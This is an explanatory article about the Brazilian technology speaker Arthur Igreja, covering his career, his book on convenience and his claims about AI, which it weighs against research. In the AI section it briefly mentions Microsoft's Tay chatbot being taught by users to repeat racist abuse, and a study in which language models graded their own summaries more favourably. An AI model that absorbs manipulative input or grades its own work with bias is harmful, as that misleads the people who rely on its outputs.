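# Arthur Igreja: career, book and public views on technology

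## Who is Arthur Igreja, and how did he become a speaker on technology?

Arthur Igreja is a Brazilian keynote speaker and author on innovation, technology trends and artificial intelligence (AI). He co-founded AAA Inovação, a Brazilian platform that taught people about innovation, and wrote *Conveniência é o nome do negócio* ("Convenience is the name of the business"), a book about saving customers time and effort. He speaks at trade fairs and business conferences, and in October 2026 the news portal iG listed him among its technology columnists.

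### Keynote speakers and futurists in Brazil

Companies, trade associations and event organisers pay a keynote speaker (*palestrante*) to give the main talk. Brazil has many events where they can speak. Leme (2026), in *SP2B, o “SXSW brasileiro”, estreia no Ibirapuera neste domingo*, reported 750 panels at a single São Paulo event in August 2026, with AI an important theme.

The talks tend to combine a large claim about the times with advice for managers. In June 2026, the entrepreneur Gil Giardelli spoke about strategy and technology in "exponential times" at a business event in Vitória. *‘Bem-vindos à era após a startup’, diz Gil Giardelli* (Labate, 2026) reports his argument that biotechnology, AI and computing are speeding up change in markets and in how people work, learn and relate to one another.

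Some speakers who describe likely changes in technology and society use the title of futurist, which requires no licence or degree. Neil Redding appeared under that title at Rio Innovation Week in August 2026 and told the audience that AI is turning people from doers into decision-makers. Palmeira (2026) reports in *Com a IA, estamos mudando de executores para tomadores de decisão* that Redding supported this with a survey in which more than 80% of companies had no job that took AI's new abilities into account. Igreja works in a similar way and relied on consultancies' projections in at least one keynote.

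Agencies sell these speakers through brochures, which give a fair idea of what clients pay for. Polo Palestrantes' *Léo Carraretto* presents an "entrepreneur, futurist and international speaker" who also founded a school of innovation. The same agency's *Tony Ventura* advertises a university post, an indoor drone show, a robot dog and a total audience of more than 200,000. The agency promotes a third speaker, Igor Drudi, as a guarantee of engagement, learning and entertainment, and calls him a "2x TEDx Speaker".

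That last credential refers to TEDx, which TED, the American conference organisation, describes as a programme of local, self-organised events. TED provides general guidance and sets some rules, and a local team organises each event. For example, an organiser and a co-organiser from Uberaba, in the state of Minas Gerais, held one at an innovation centre in the town in May 2025.

A TEDx invitation is evidence that a local team thought someone worth hearing. It is weak evidence of anything else, since TED's headquarters did not organise the event and a slot on the programme does not establish that the speaker's claims are right. Publicity tends to obscure these limits. TEDxPorto's *Marcos Piangers*, a biography of another Brazilian speaker, lists five TEDx appearances and calls TEDx "the biggest ideas conference in the world", which is hard to reconcile with TED's own description. The press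 reports of Igreja's talks do not mention TEDx and introduce him through his writing, his platform and the number of conferences he has addressed.

### AAA Inovação

The Triple A platform is the earliest part of Igreja's career with a known date. MundoCoop, an outlet that covers Brazil's cooperatives, names him as a co-founder. Another co-founder, the economist Ricardo Amorim, said in a December 2022 interview that he had founded it five years earlier with two partners, which puts the start at about 2017 (Nogueira, 2022, *Ricardo Amorim*). He did not name the partners in that answer, but Igreja would be one of the two.

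Amorim was a useful partner for Igreja in such a business. He also worked in the speaking trade, running Ricam Consultoria, which sells consultancy and talks on business and the world economy. Nogueira introduced him as the biggest Brazilian influencer on LinkedIn.

According to Amorim, the founders started from the idea that innovation had to come from below. If they could interest more and more people in the subject, those people would press their employers to take it seriously, and the companies would change. This helps explain why the founders built an education business for a wide public rather than a consultancy for a few large clients.

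Amorim later decided that pressure from below was welcome but not enough, so he set up a separate mentoring programme for senior people in large organisations and start-ups. He then found that executives could achieve little if the board of directors did not treat innovation as a priority, and concluded that he had to reach board members too. This is Amorim's account of how his own views changed, and Igreja's may have developed differently.

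By 2019 the platform had grown beyond its founders enough to have a head of product and innovation, Tiago Amaral. Champions Speakers' *Tiago Amaral* calls AAA Inovação "one of the largest innovation-focused education companies in Brazil". This claim deserves little weight, because the page gives no revenue or student numbers and the agency was trying to hire Amaral out as a speaker. Amaral co-founded a different training company, Inevitable, in 2021.

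It is less clear how the platform fared afterwards. Nogueira and MundoCoop both identify its founders by their connection with it, but that doesn't show the company is still trading, since people keep the title "co-founder" even after a company closes.

Little is documented about Igreja's life before AAA Inovação. Neither MundoCoop nor Expansão, a news outlet that covered one of his keynotes, mentions a degree, an earlier employer or a teaching post, or gives a date for any move into full-time speaking. His work at AAA Inovação may have led to speaking, since helping to run a business that teaches innovation would have given him both material for talks and a reason to give them, but this is a guess from the order of events.

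### On stage and in print

These outlets cover two of his talks, which show the kind of event he is booked for. At the Expoagas trade fair, he gave the main lecture (*palestra magna*), "Humanising Digital Transformation", on the closing day. At the second CoopsParty Summit, a two-day innovation event for cooperatives in Goiânia, he was a featured speaker, presenting "The Best of Technology with the Best of People".

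The titles are similar. Igreja told MundoCoop that he tries to show audiences how to balance the newest technology with *humanização* (humanisation), his word for keeping personal contact, feeling and judgement in a business that automates. The theme suits a speaker with such varied clients, since a supplier at a trade fair and the manager of a cooperative can both apply it to their own customers.

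The cooperatives' organisation for the state of Goiás and the local Catholic university organised the Goiânia event. They put attendance at more than 1,000 people, including cooperative leaders, members and staff, students, start-ups and investors. That figure covers the whole programme, so it is at best a rough upper limit on the audience for Igreja's session. The MundoCoop article is a preview that quotes only Igreja and ends with a description of the summit and its website, so it is decent evidence that he was booked but not of how his talk was received.

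Expansão credits Igreja with "more than 150" national and international conferences over his career. It says he has them on his CV, which suggests that the number came from a speaker's biography rather than a reporter's count. The figure is plausible, since someone who gives two talks a month passes 150 in a little over six years. But it doesn't distinguish keynotes from panel appearances, and it isn't comparable to a total like Ventura's 200,000, which counts viewers rather than conferences.

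Besides speaking at events, Igreja has a place among the technology columnists on the portal iG. In October 2026, the menu of technology columns shown with Cortella's *A esperança venceu o medo* (2026) listed only Igreja, the astronaut Marcos Pontes, Gilberto Namastech and Pedro Cortella. Being on such a short list means that the portal presents him to general readers as one of its regular voices on technology, but it doesn't show how many people read him.

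### "Innovation on stage"

Some people in Brazilian technology are critical of this trade. Silvio Meira, one of the founders of Porto Digital, the technology district in Recife, said that Brazil is the world champion of innovation on stage, and Grupo Amanhã used the line as the headline of *O Brasil é o campeão mundial de inovação de palcos*. Meira warned companies that truly innovative ideas must at least be tested. Mazaki (2026) made a related complaint in a June column, *Inovação não é marketing, é competitividade*, writing that "innovation" has become too comfortable a word, one that fits any pitch or campaign, and that companies now mistake marketing for competitiveness.

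Meira's remark is about a national habit, not Igreja in particular, but it applies to anyone who earns a living by talking about innovation. Igreja has a partial answer to it because he helped start a company that found a market and hired people, which a speaking career doesn't require.

The answer is only partial because AAA Inovação sold lessons in innovation. Its customers showed by paying that they wanted to learn about the subject, but that doesn't establish whether the lessons worked when they returned to their jobs, which is what Meira cares about.

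Amorim's story is the closest thing to a test in the platform's history. The founders bet that enthusiasm from below would change companies, and Amorim, one of those founders, revised the theory after watching the results. Amorim also told Nogueira that companies should experiment freely, accept that most attempts may fail, and keep daily operations running like a Swiss watch so that they can withstand the failures. Meira would presumably agree with much of that, but the revision and the advice are both Amorim's. Neither MundoCoop nor Expansão reports a comparable test for Igreja, in which a company followed his recommendations and measured what happened.

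## What does his book say about convenience?

*Conveniência é o nome do negócio* ("Convenience is the name of the business") states its main claim in its title. Convenience means saving customers time and effort in choosing, buying, using or returning something. The title suggests that a company should start from convenience and treat price and quality as secondary, which is a stronger claim than that convenience helps to sell things, something few managers would dispute.

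Igreja has explained some of his reasoning about saving customers' time in talks on AI. Neither MundoCoop nor Expansão connects these remarks with the book, so they aren't evidence of what he wrote in it.

### Transactions and relationships

Igreja told MundoCoop that companies should use technology for "more transactional" matters. He thinks many do the opposite, using people for work that technology would do better and technology where the relationship matters more.

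A credit cooperative would follow this advice by letting members pay bills by phone and keeping its staff for conversations such as renegotiating a farmer's loan after a bad harvest. Making members queue to pay bills while a chatbot handles their questions about such a loan would be the mistake Igreja describes.

The distinction helps managers see where they can save time, but it is harder to apply than it sounds. Rebooking a cancelled flight looks like a transaction, but a passenger who is about to miss a funeral may badly want to talk to someone. Igreja did not give MundoCoop a test for sorting such cases or name a company that gets the balance right or wrong.

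### Why customers might pay for saved time

The usual explanation is that people feel short of time. The Brazilian retail trade outlet Mercado&Consumo already offered it in March 2014, when it described a generation of "hyperconvenient" consumers. It argued that people had more of almost everything except time, and that online shopping and mobile phones had helped create the new habits.

More recent survey evidence is consistent with this. Grupo Amanhã's *Falta de tempo aumenta a busca por conforto no consumo* reports that 77% of Brazilians consider time for themselves a privilege. The figure comes from Casa Mundo Latam, a market research consultancy that studied how tiredness and lack of time affect what people buy. The article lists paying more for fast delivery among the habits that are becoming more common.

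This is weak support for the claim in Igreja's title, because someone can regard free time as a privilege and still choose the cheapest delivery. The survey also concerns an "I deserve it" economy, in which people treat themselves after a hard day. Some of those treats, such as the article's example of ordering an unusual meal, have little to do with saving time.

Price matters even to convenience-store customers. When they weighed store features against one another in a survey, location, price and service mattered most, ahead of opening hours, product mix and atmosphere. Location is itself a form of convenience, so the result partly supports Igreja. But long opening hours are also convenient, and they mattered less than price.

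### An airport check-in, step by step

At Expoagas, Igreja said bots help people quickly complete tasks such as purchases, check-ins and financial matters. He did not break any of these tasks down, but it is easy to do so for a flight.

A passenger who checks in at the airport goes through six steps: finding the airline's desk, joining the queue, handing over a document, answering the clerk's questions, choosing a seat and taking the boarding pass. The passenger waits twice, in the queue and while the clerk types, and has to decide two things, how much time to allow for the queue and where to sit.

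On a phone, the same passenger opens the airline's message, confirms some details, chooses a seat and saves the pass. This removes two steps, one decision and, if the software works, both waits. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding the queue, since the remaining steps take about as much attention as before. The passenger also does some of the clerk's typing, which saves the airline money even if it saves the passenger no effort.

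Passengers with a suitcase to drop off gain less, because they still have to stand in line. A passenger can end up worse off if the name on the ticket doesn't match the passport and the bot can't correct it. An airline that counted only the steps in a normal check-in would miss both problems.

### Five kinds of convenience

Marketing researchers have a more exact vocabulary for this. Leonard Berry, Kathleen Seiders and Dhruv Grewal (2002), in *Understanding Service Convenience*, defined it in terms of the time and effort that consumers believe they spend on buying or using a service. They divided it by stage:

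- **Decision convenience** concerns the time and effort of choosing what to buy and from whom.
- **Access convenience** concerns reaching the service and getting it started.
- **Transaction convenience** concerns completing the purchase, including payment.
- **Benefit convenience** concerns getting the thing the customer actually came for.
- **Post-benefit convenience** concerns going back to the company afterwards, for example to return a product or report a fault.

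Phone check-in mainly improves access. It doesn't improve benefit convenience, since the flight takes just as long, and it doesn't help a passenger trace a lost bag the next day. Igreja's other two examples, purchases and financial matters, are largely about transactions. These are natural places to start because the tasks are repetitive and easy to count. But a business with convenience as its guiding principle would also have to work on returns and complaints, where saving the customer's time may cost the company money.

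The 2002 article is a conceptual framework, so it can't show that convenience benefits businesses. Pereira (2009), in *A aplicação do Modelo “Serviço de Conveniência” no Retalho de Conveniência Português*, later applied a service convenience model to shops at Portuguese petrol stations, where drivers stopping for fuel can avoid a second trip.

Purchase records are a better test than opinions. In *Do Satisfied Customers Buy More?* (2005), Seiders, Glenn Voss, Grewal and colleagues combined a survey of a retailer's customers with data on what they later bought. They found that the link between satisfaction and repeat purchases depended partly on convenience. This suggests that convenience has a more modest role than Igreja's title gives it, helping a company turn goodwill into sales once it has that goodwill.

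### Does less effort make customers loyal?

Matthew Dixon, Karen Freeman and Nicholas Toman made the best-known business case for saving customers effort in *Stop Trying to Delight Your Customers* (2010). Their employer, the Corporate Executive Board, surveyed more than 75,000 people who had recently dealt with a company by phone or through a self-service channel such as a website. Loyalty meant intending to keep buying, spend more, or speak well of the company.

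Dixon and colleagues found that exceeding customers' expectations made them only slightly more loyal than meeting their needs. The amount of effort customers had to make mattered much more. The researchers measured this by asking customers to rate the effort they personally had to put into handling their request, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Among those who reported low effort, 94% intended to buy again and 88% intended to spend more. Only 1% of them said they would speak badly of the company, compared with 81% of those who reported high effort.

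The survey also measured the sources of this effort. About 62% of customers had to contact the company repeatedly to resolve an issue, 59% had been transferred and 56% had to explain the problem again. In 57% of cases, the customer had to switch from the website to the phone. Automation can therefore make service less convenient, since a self-service page that fails adds a step.

These results fit Igreja's general view quite well, but they don't prove it. The survey covered service contacts, which often begin because something has gone wrong, and removing an annoyance then is different from winning a new customer. People also reported their effort and their loyalty in the same questionnaire, so a customer who already disliked the company might have remembered the call as harder than it was. Customers who say they will buy again also may not do so.

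Evert de Haan, Peter Verhoef and Thorsten Wiesel later compared how well effort scores, satisfaction and willingness to recommend predicted which customers stayed. Their 2015 paper, *The predictive ability of different customer feedback metrics for retention*, covered customers of 93 firms in 18 industries. The share of customers who gave one of the top two satisfaction ratings was the best predictor overall. The best measure varied by industry, and combining several improved the predictions.

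So effort is probably worth measuring, but a company would be mistaken to measure only that. De Haan and colleagues compared survey questions, and a poor question can hide a real effect. Dixon's group later replaced the original wording with a statement that the company had made the issue easy to handle, and asked customers how much they agreed.

### The case against convenience

All this research is about whether convenience is good for companies. In *The Tyranny of Convenience*, a 2018 essay in the *New York Times*, Columbia University law professor Tim Wu asked whether it is good for people. He accepted that convenience is enormously powerful and that labour-saving machines had freed people from drudgery, but he objected that a life organised around ease loses the activities that give it character. He wrote that convenience is "all destination and no journey", and that taking a cable car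 to the top of a mountain is different from climbing it.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people value what they have worked for. In *The IKEA Effect*, Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely (2012) had some participants assemble a plain storage box and gave others the same box ready-made. Those who had built the box bid an average of 78 cents to keep it, while the others bid 48 cents. The sums were small and the object trivial, so the result doesn't justify bringing back airline queues, but it does count against the assumption that customers benefit whenever a company removes effort.

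Wu also argued that convenience favours monopoly. The easier Amazon is to use, the more customers and power it gains, which helps it become even easier to use. This ought to worry the cooperatives and retailers in Igreja's audiences more than the point about mountains. If convenience is the name of the business, the largest companies may win most of the business, because they can spread the cost of fast delivery and good software over far more customers.

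A partial reply is that companies should remove effort selectively. Penguin Livros' *Projeto Fricção* (2025), the Portuguese edition of a book by Robert Sutton and Huggy Rao, begins with people who feel exhausted by obstacles in their organisations. One such obstacle is a healthcare chief executive who bombarded thousands of employees with long, complicated emails. The English edition's subtitle, however, is about making the right things easier and the wrong things harder.

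Brazil has a good example of the second half of that advice. In October 2021, its central bank introduced a default limit of R$1,000 on night-time transfers between individuals through Pix, the country's instant payment system, because criminals were kidnapping people and forcing them to send money. Customers could ask for a higher limit, but their bank had to wait at least a day before granting it, an inconvenience that protected them.

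Wu is concerned with what people stop doing for themselves. In his remarks, Igreja instead argues for keeping people in relational work because customers feel lonely and anxious and value personal contact. He cited consultancies' surveys at Expoagas to support this claim about customers. A hotel that automates payments and keeps a warm, attentive receptionist to arrange everything else follows Igreja's advice, but its guests have no more to do for themselves than before.

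## What does he say about artificial intelligence and its effects on people?

Igreja is enthusiastic about what AI can do for companies, but he wants judgement and personal contact left to people. He said this at Expoagas, the supermarket trade fair in the state of Rio Grande do Sul, and to MundoCoop before the CoopsParty Summit. Expansão gives the date of the Expoagas talk only as Thursday the 22nd. The talk was almost certainly in 2024, because the fair takes place in August and that is the only year since ChatGPT's release in which 22 August was a Thursday. The MundoCoop article probably appeared that November.

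AI has changed a great deal since then, which affects some of his claims more than others. Neither outlet quotes him on whether AI will destroy jobs, or on education, fraud, deepfakes, social media, regulation or the risks of more advanced systems. His iG column may cover any of these topics, and what he said at a supermarket fair is not a reliable guide to his views on them.

### The talk at Expoagas

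Igreja said at the fair that generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request, was bringing real revolutions and very positive effects. He forecast large productivity gains for retailers and said that service bots were improving every day by dealing with customers.

He also warned against making everything "artificial and technological". AI automates processes, analyses data, creates images and proposes content, but in his view it does so without critical capacity (*sem capacidade crítica*). To use it properly, people therefore have to think and keep learning.

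He based his case for humanisation on customers. According to Expansão, he said that what people value most has to do with feelings, experiences, "exchanges of energy" and connections. He told the audience that the biggest proof was that they had all come to the fair in person.

That proof is weaker than it seems, because supermarket owners go to Expoagas to compare suppliers and negotiate prices as well as to meet people, and anyone who preferred to do business by phone wasn't there.

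### US$240 billion for retailers

Igreja said that reports from global consultancies forecast productivity gains of more than US$240 billion in retail alone within three to five years. He didn't name the consultancies in the remarks that Expansão quotes.

The closest match is *LLM to ROI*, an article published by the consultancy McKinsey in August 2024. It estimated that generative AI could create $240 billion to $390 billion in economic value for retailers, or 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points of extra margin. If this was his source, he quoted the number correctly and used the low end of the range.

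He was less careful about what the number meant, presenting McKinsey's estimate of what retailers could gain as what the gains "will be". The difference matters because few retailers were close to achieving those gains. Only two of the more than 50 retail executives McKinsey surveyed said they had put generative AI to work across their whole organisation. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, which is a reason to treat even its lower figure with some caution.

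For a supermarket with sales of R$100 million a year, 1.2 percentage points would be worth R$1.2 million, which is a lot in a trade with thin margins. But if every rival makes the same saving, competition may force supermarkets to pass much of it on to shoppers through lower prices, and the owners in the audience would keep less than the forecast gain.

Counting from the talk, the forecast falls due between August 2027 and August 2029, so it's too early to judge it. In an early study from Denmark, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard looked at 25,000 workers in occupations where chatbots seemed likely to help. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average, and the researchers found no measurable effect on earnings or hours. Their data stop in 2024, though, and the models have improved a lot since then.

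### How service bots learn

Igreja said that service bots learn by interacting with us, and so every day they acquire a "gigantic" capacity to solve complex problems. This is roughly true of the whole service operation but misleading about the bot itself.

Training sets a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, and these normally stay fixed while a chatbot built on the model talks to customers. The bot can take account of what a customer wrote earlier in the conversation, and some bots keep notes between visits. For the kind of improvement Igreja described, someone usually has to read the transcripts and correct the help pages the bot uses, or a developer has to train a new version on selected conversations.

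The selection of data that an AI system learns from is important. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that adapted to the messages people sent it. Users taught it to repeat racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

Learning from well-chosen conversations can work very well. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom had an AI tool that suggested replies based on patterns in past conversations, including those of the best agents. Agents who used the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced staff gained most, while the most experienced gained little. This is good evidence for Igreja's general point, though the tool learned from skilled employees as well as from customers.

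### Why he thinks adaptation is obligatory

Igreja told MundoCoop that organisations must now commit to innovation. He said technology, behaviour, the economy and politics are all changing, and the more they change, the more organisations, including cooperatives, have to adapt.

The argument is a good reason to pay attention, but it doesn't help a cooperative decide what to buy. Sometimes the best response to a fast-changing technology is to wait a year, since the tools may be better and cheaper by then. Igreja's argument would need an estimate of what a cooperative would lose by waiting, and he didn't give MundoCoop one.

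PwC's *Barômetro de Empregos de IA 2026* (2026) reports that Brazilian job vacancies requiring AI skills rose by almost 119,000 in 2025. Employers evidently want these skills more than they did, but the increase equals well under 1% of the more than 20 million formal hires Brazilian companies make each year. Job advertisements also show what employers asked for, which may differ from what new employees end up doing. For most organisations, "obligatory" still looked too strong in 2025, though that may soon change.

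Igreja's most concrete example has held up better. He told MundoCoop that generative AI expands people's abilities, letting someone develop software without necessarily knowing how to program. A few months later, in February 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for building software by describing what you want and accepting the code that comes back. Collins Dictionary named it word of the year for 2025.

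People who can't read the code may miss its security flaws. The security company Veracode tested more than 100 language models in 2025 and found that 45% of their code samples contained a known type of security flaw, though newer models may do better. A cooperative could reasonably let a clerk build a tool for scheduling deliveries, but it should get an expert to check one that stores members' bank details.

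### Which work should go to machines?

Igreja's rule is to use technology for transactions and people for relationships. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, seems to have broken it, though Igreja didn't give this example. In February 2024, Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human agent.

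Klarna kept the assistant, however, and the agents in Brynjolfsson's study stayed in charge of their conversations while taking suggestions from the AI. In both companies, the useful question was how to combine a person and a machine on the same task, which a rule that sorts tasks into two groups doesn't answer.

Palmeira reports that another speaker, Neil Redding, argues that people are becoming decision-makers. On that view, a cashier's future lies in deciding what the machines should do. Igreja's view implies that it lies at least as much in talking to customers. A retailer would train staff differently depending on which view it accepted, because a cashier who is good at one of these tasks may be poor at the other.

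Igreja's division also assumes that machines take the simpler work, which is becoming harder to defend. According to PwC, AI takes on the complex work in 52% of advertised jobs.

AI can compete with people even at emotional support. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak had people describe a difficult situation and then read a reply. Replies written by AI made them feel more heard than those written by humans, but they felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI.

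This supports Igreja's case, though perhaps not in the way he would choose. It suggests that people value personal contact partly because they know a person has made the effort, however well or badly the message is written. A company could exploit that by disguising its bot as an employee. Anyone who wants humanisation to mean more than a warm tone should insist that customers know whether they are dealing with a person or a bot.

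### "Without critical capacity"

Igreja's phrase could mean that AI can't tell a good answer from a bad one. That claim was already doubtful when he spoke. Four weeks earlier, Google DeepMind had announced that two of its systems had solved four of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

One of the two systems, AlphaProof, wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts an argument only if every step follows from the ones before. This check doesn't produce a proof, so AlphaProof had to search among many possible steps and pick the ones worth pursuing, which takes some critical ability. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini model solved five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. By then the phrase, read this way, was plainly wrong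 as a general statement.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a proof is either valid or not. Ordinary office work seldom has such a clear test, and a model's judgement of it can be biased. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng had language models grade summaries of news articles. The models tended to score their own summaries above others that human judges considered equally good. This bias is close to what a manager would mean by a lack of critical capacity, though the models tested are now old.

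The rest of Igreja's remark, about people using AI "in the most appropriate way", suggests a different reading, in which somebody has to decide what AI is for and answer for the results. Even if a system can solve Olympiad problems, somebody still has to decide whether a supermarket should use it to set prices or turn down job applicants.

A Canadian case shows why this matters in practice. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. When Moffatt took the airline to a tribunal, it argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812.

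Igreja was right about responsibility, but he may have been too confident that people will do the thinking. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave business cases to 758 consultants. On one case, which the researchers chose because AI would get it wrong, consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. These were highly educated people whose job is to be critical, so telling an audience to think is unlikely to be enough. A company would do better to build checks into the work, such as having employees reach a view before seeing the AI's.

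### Loneliness and the case for human contact

Expansão introduces Igreja's remark about loneliness and anxiety as a comment on AI's influence on humanity, but he doesn't blame AI in the words it quotes. He treats the trend as a reason for brands to put humanisation first.

There is decent evidence that teenagers have become lonelier. Jean Twenge and colleagues (2021), in *Worldwide increases in adolescent loneliness*, found that loneliness at school rose between 2012 and 2018 in 36 of 37 countries. Generative AI can't have caused that, since hardly anyone was using it then.

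It is harder to say whether AI now adds to the problem. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks and found that heavier users ended up lonelier. They randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how much to use it, so the finding about heavy use is only an association. People who were becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot for company, time with the chatbot may have displaced time with friends, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may have led to both.

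Whatever the answer, Igreja's advice to brands needs only the more modest claim that brief contact with staff does customers some good, which has experimental support. For *Is Efficiency Overrated?* (2014), Gillian Sandstrom and Elizabeth Dunn asked some customers at a busy Starbucks to smile and chat with the barista and others to be as efficient as possible. Those who chatted left in a better mood and with a stronger sense of belonging. The study measured feelings soon after the purchase, so it doesn't show that friendly service cures loneliness or is profitable.

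The Dutch supermarket chain Jumbo has tried something similar. In 2019 it opened a "chat checkout" for customers who weren't in a hurry and wanted to talk to the cashier, while other customers could use another till. It later announced plans for 200 chat checkouts.
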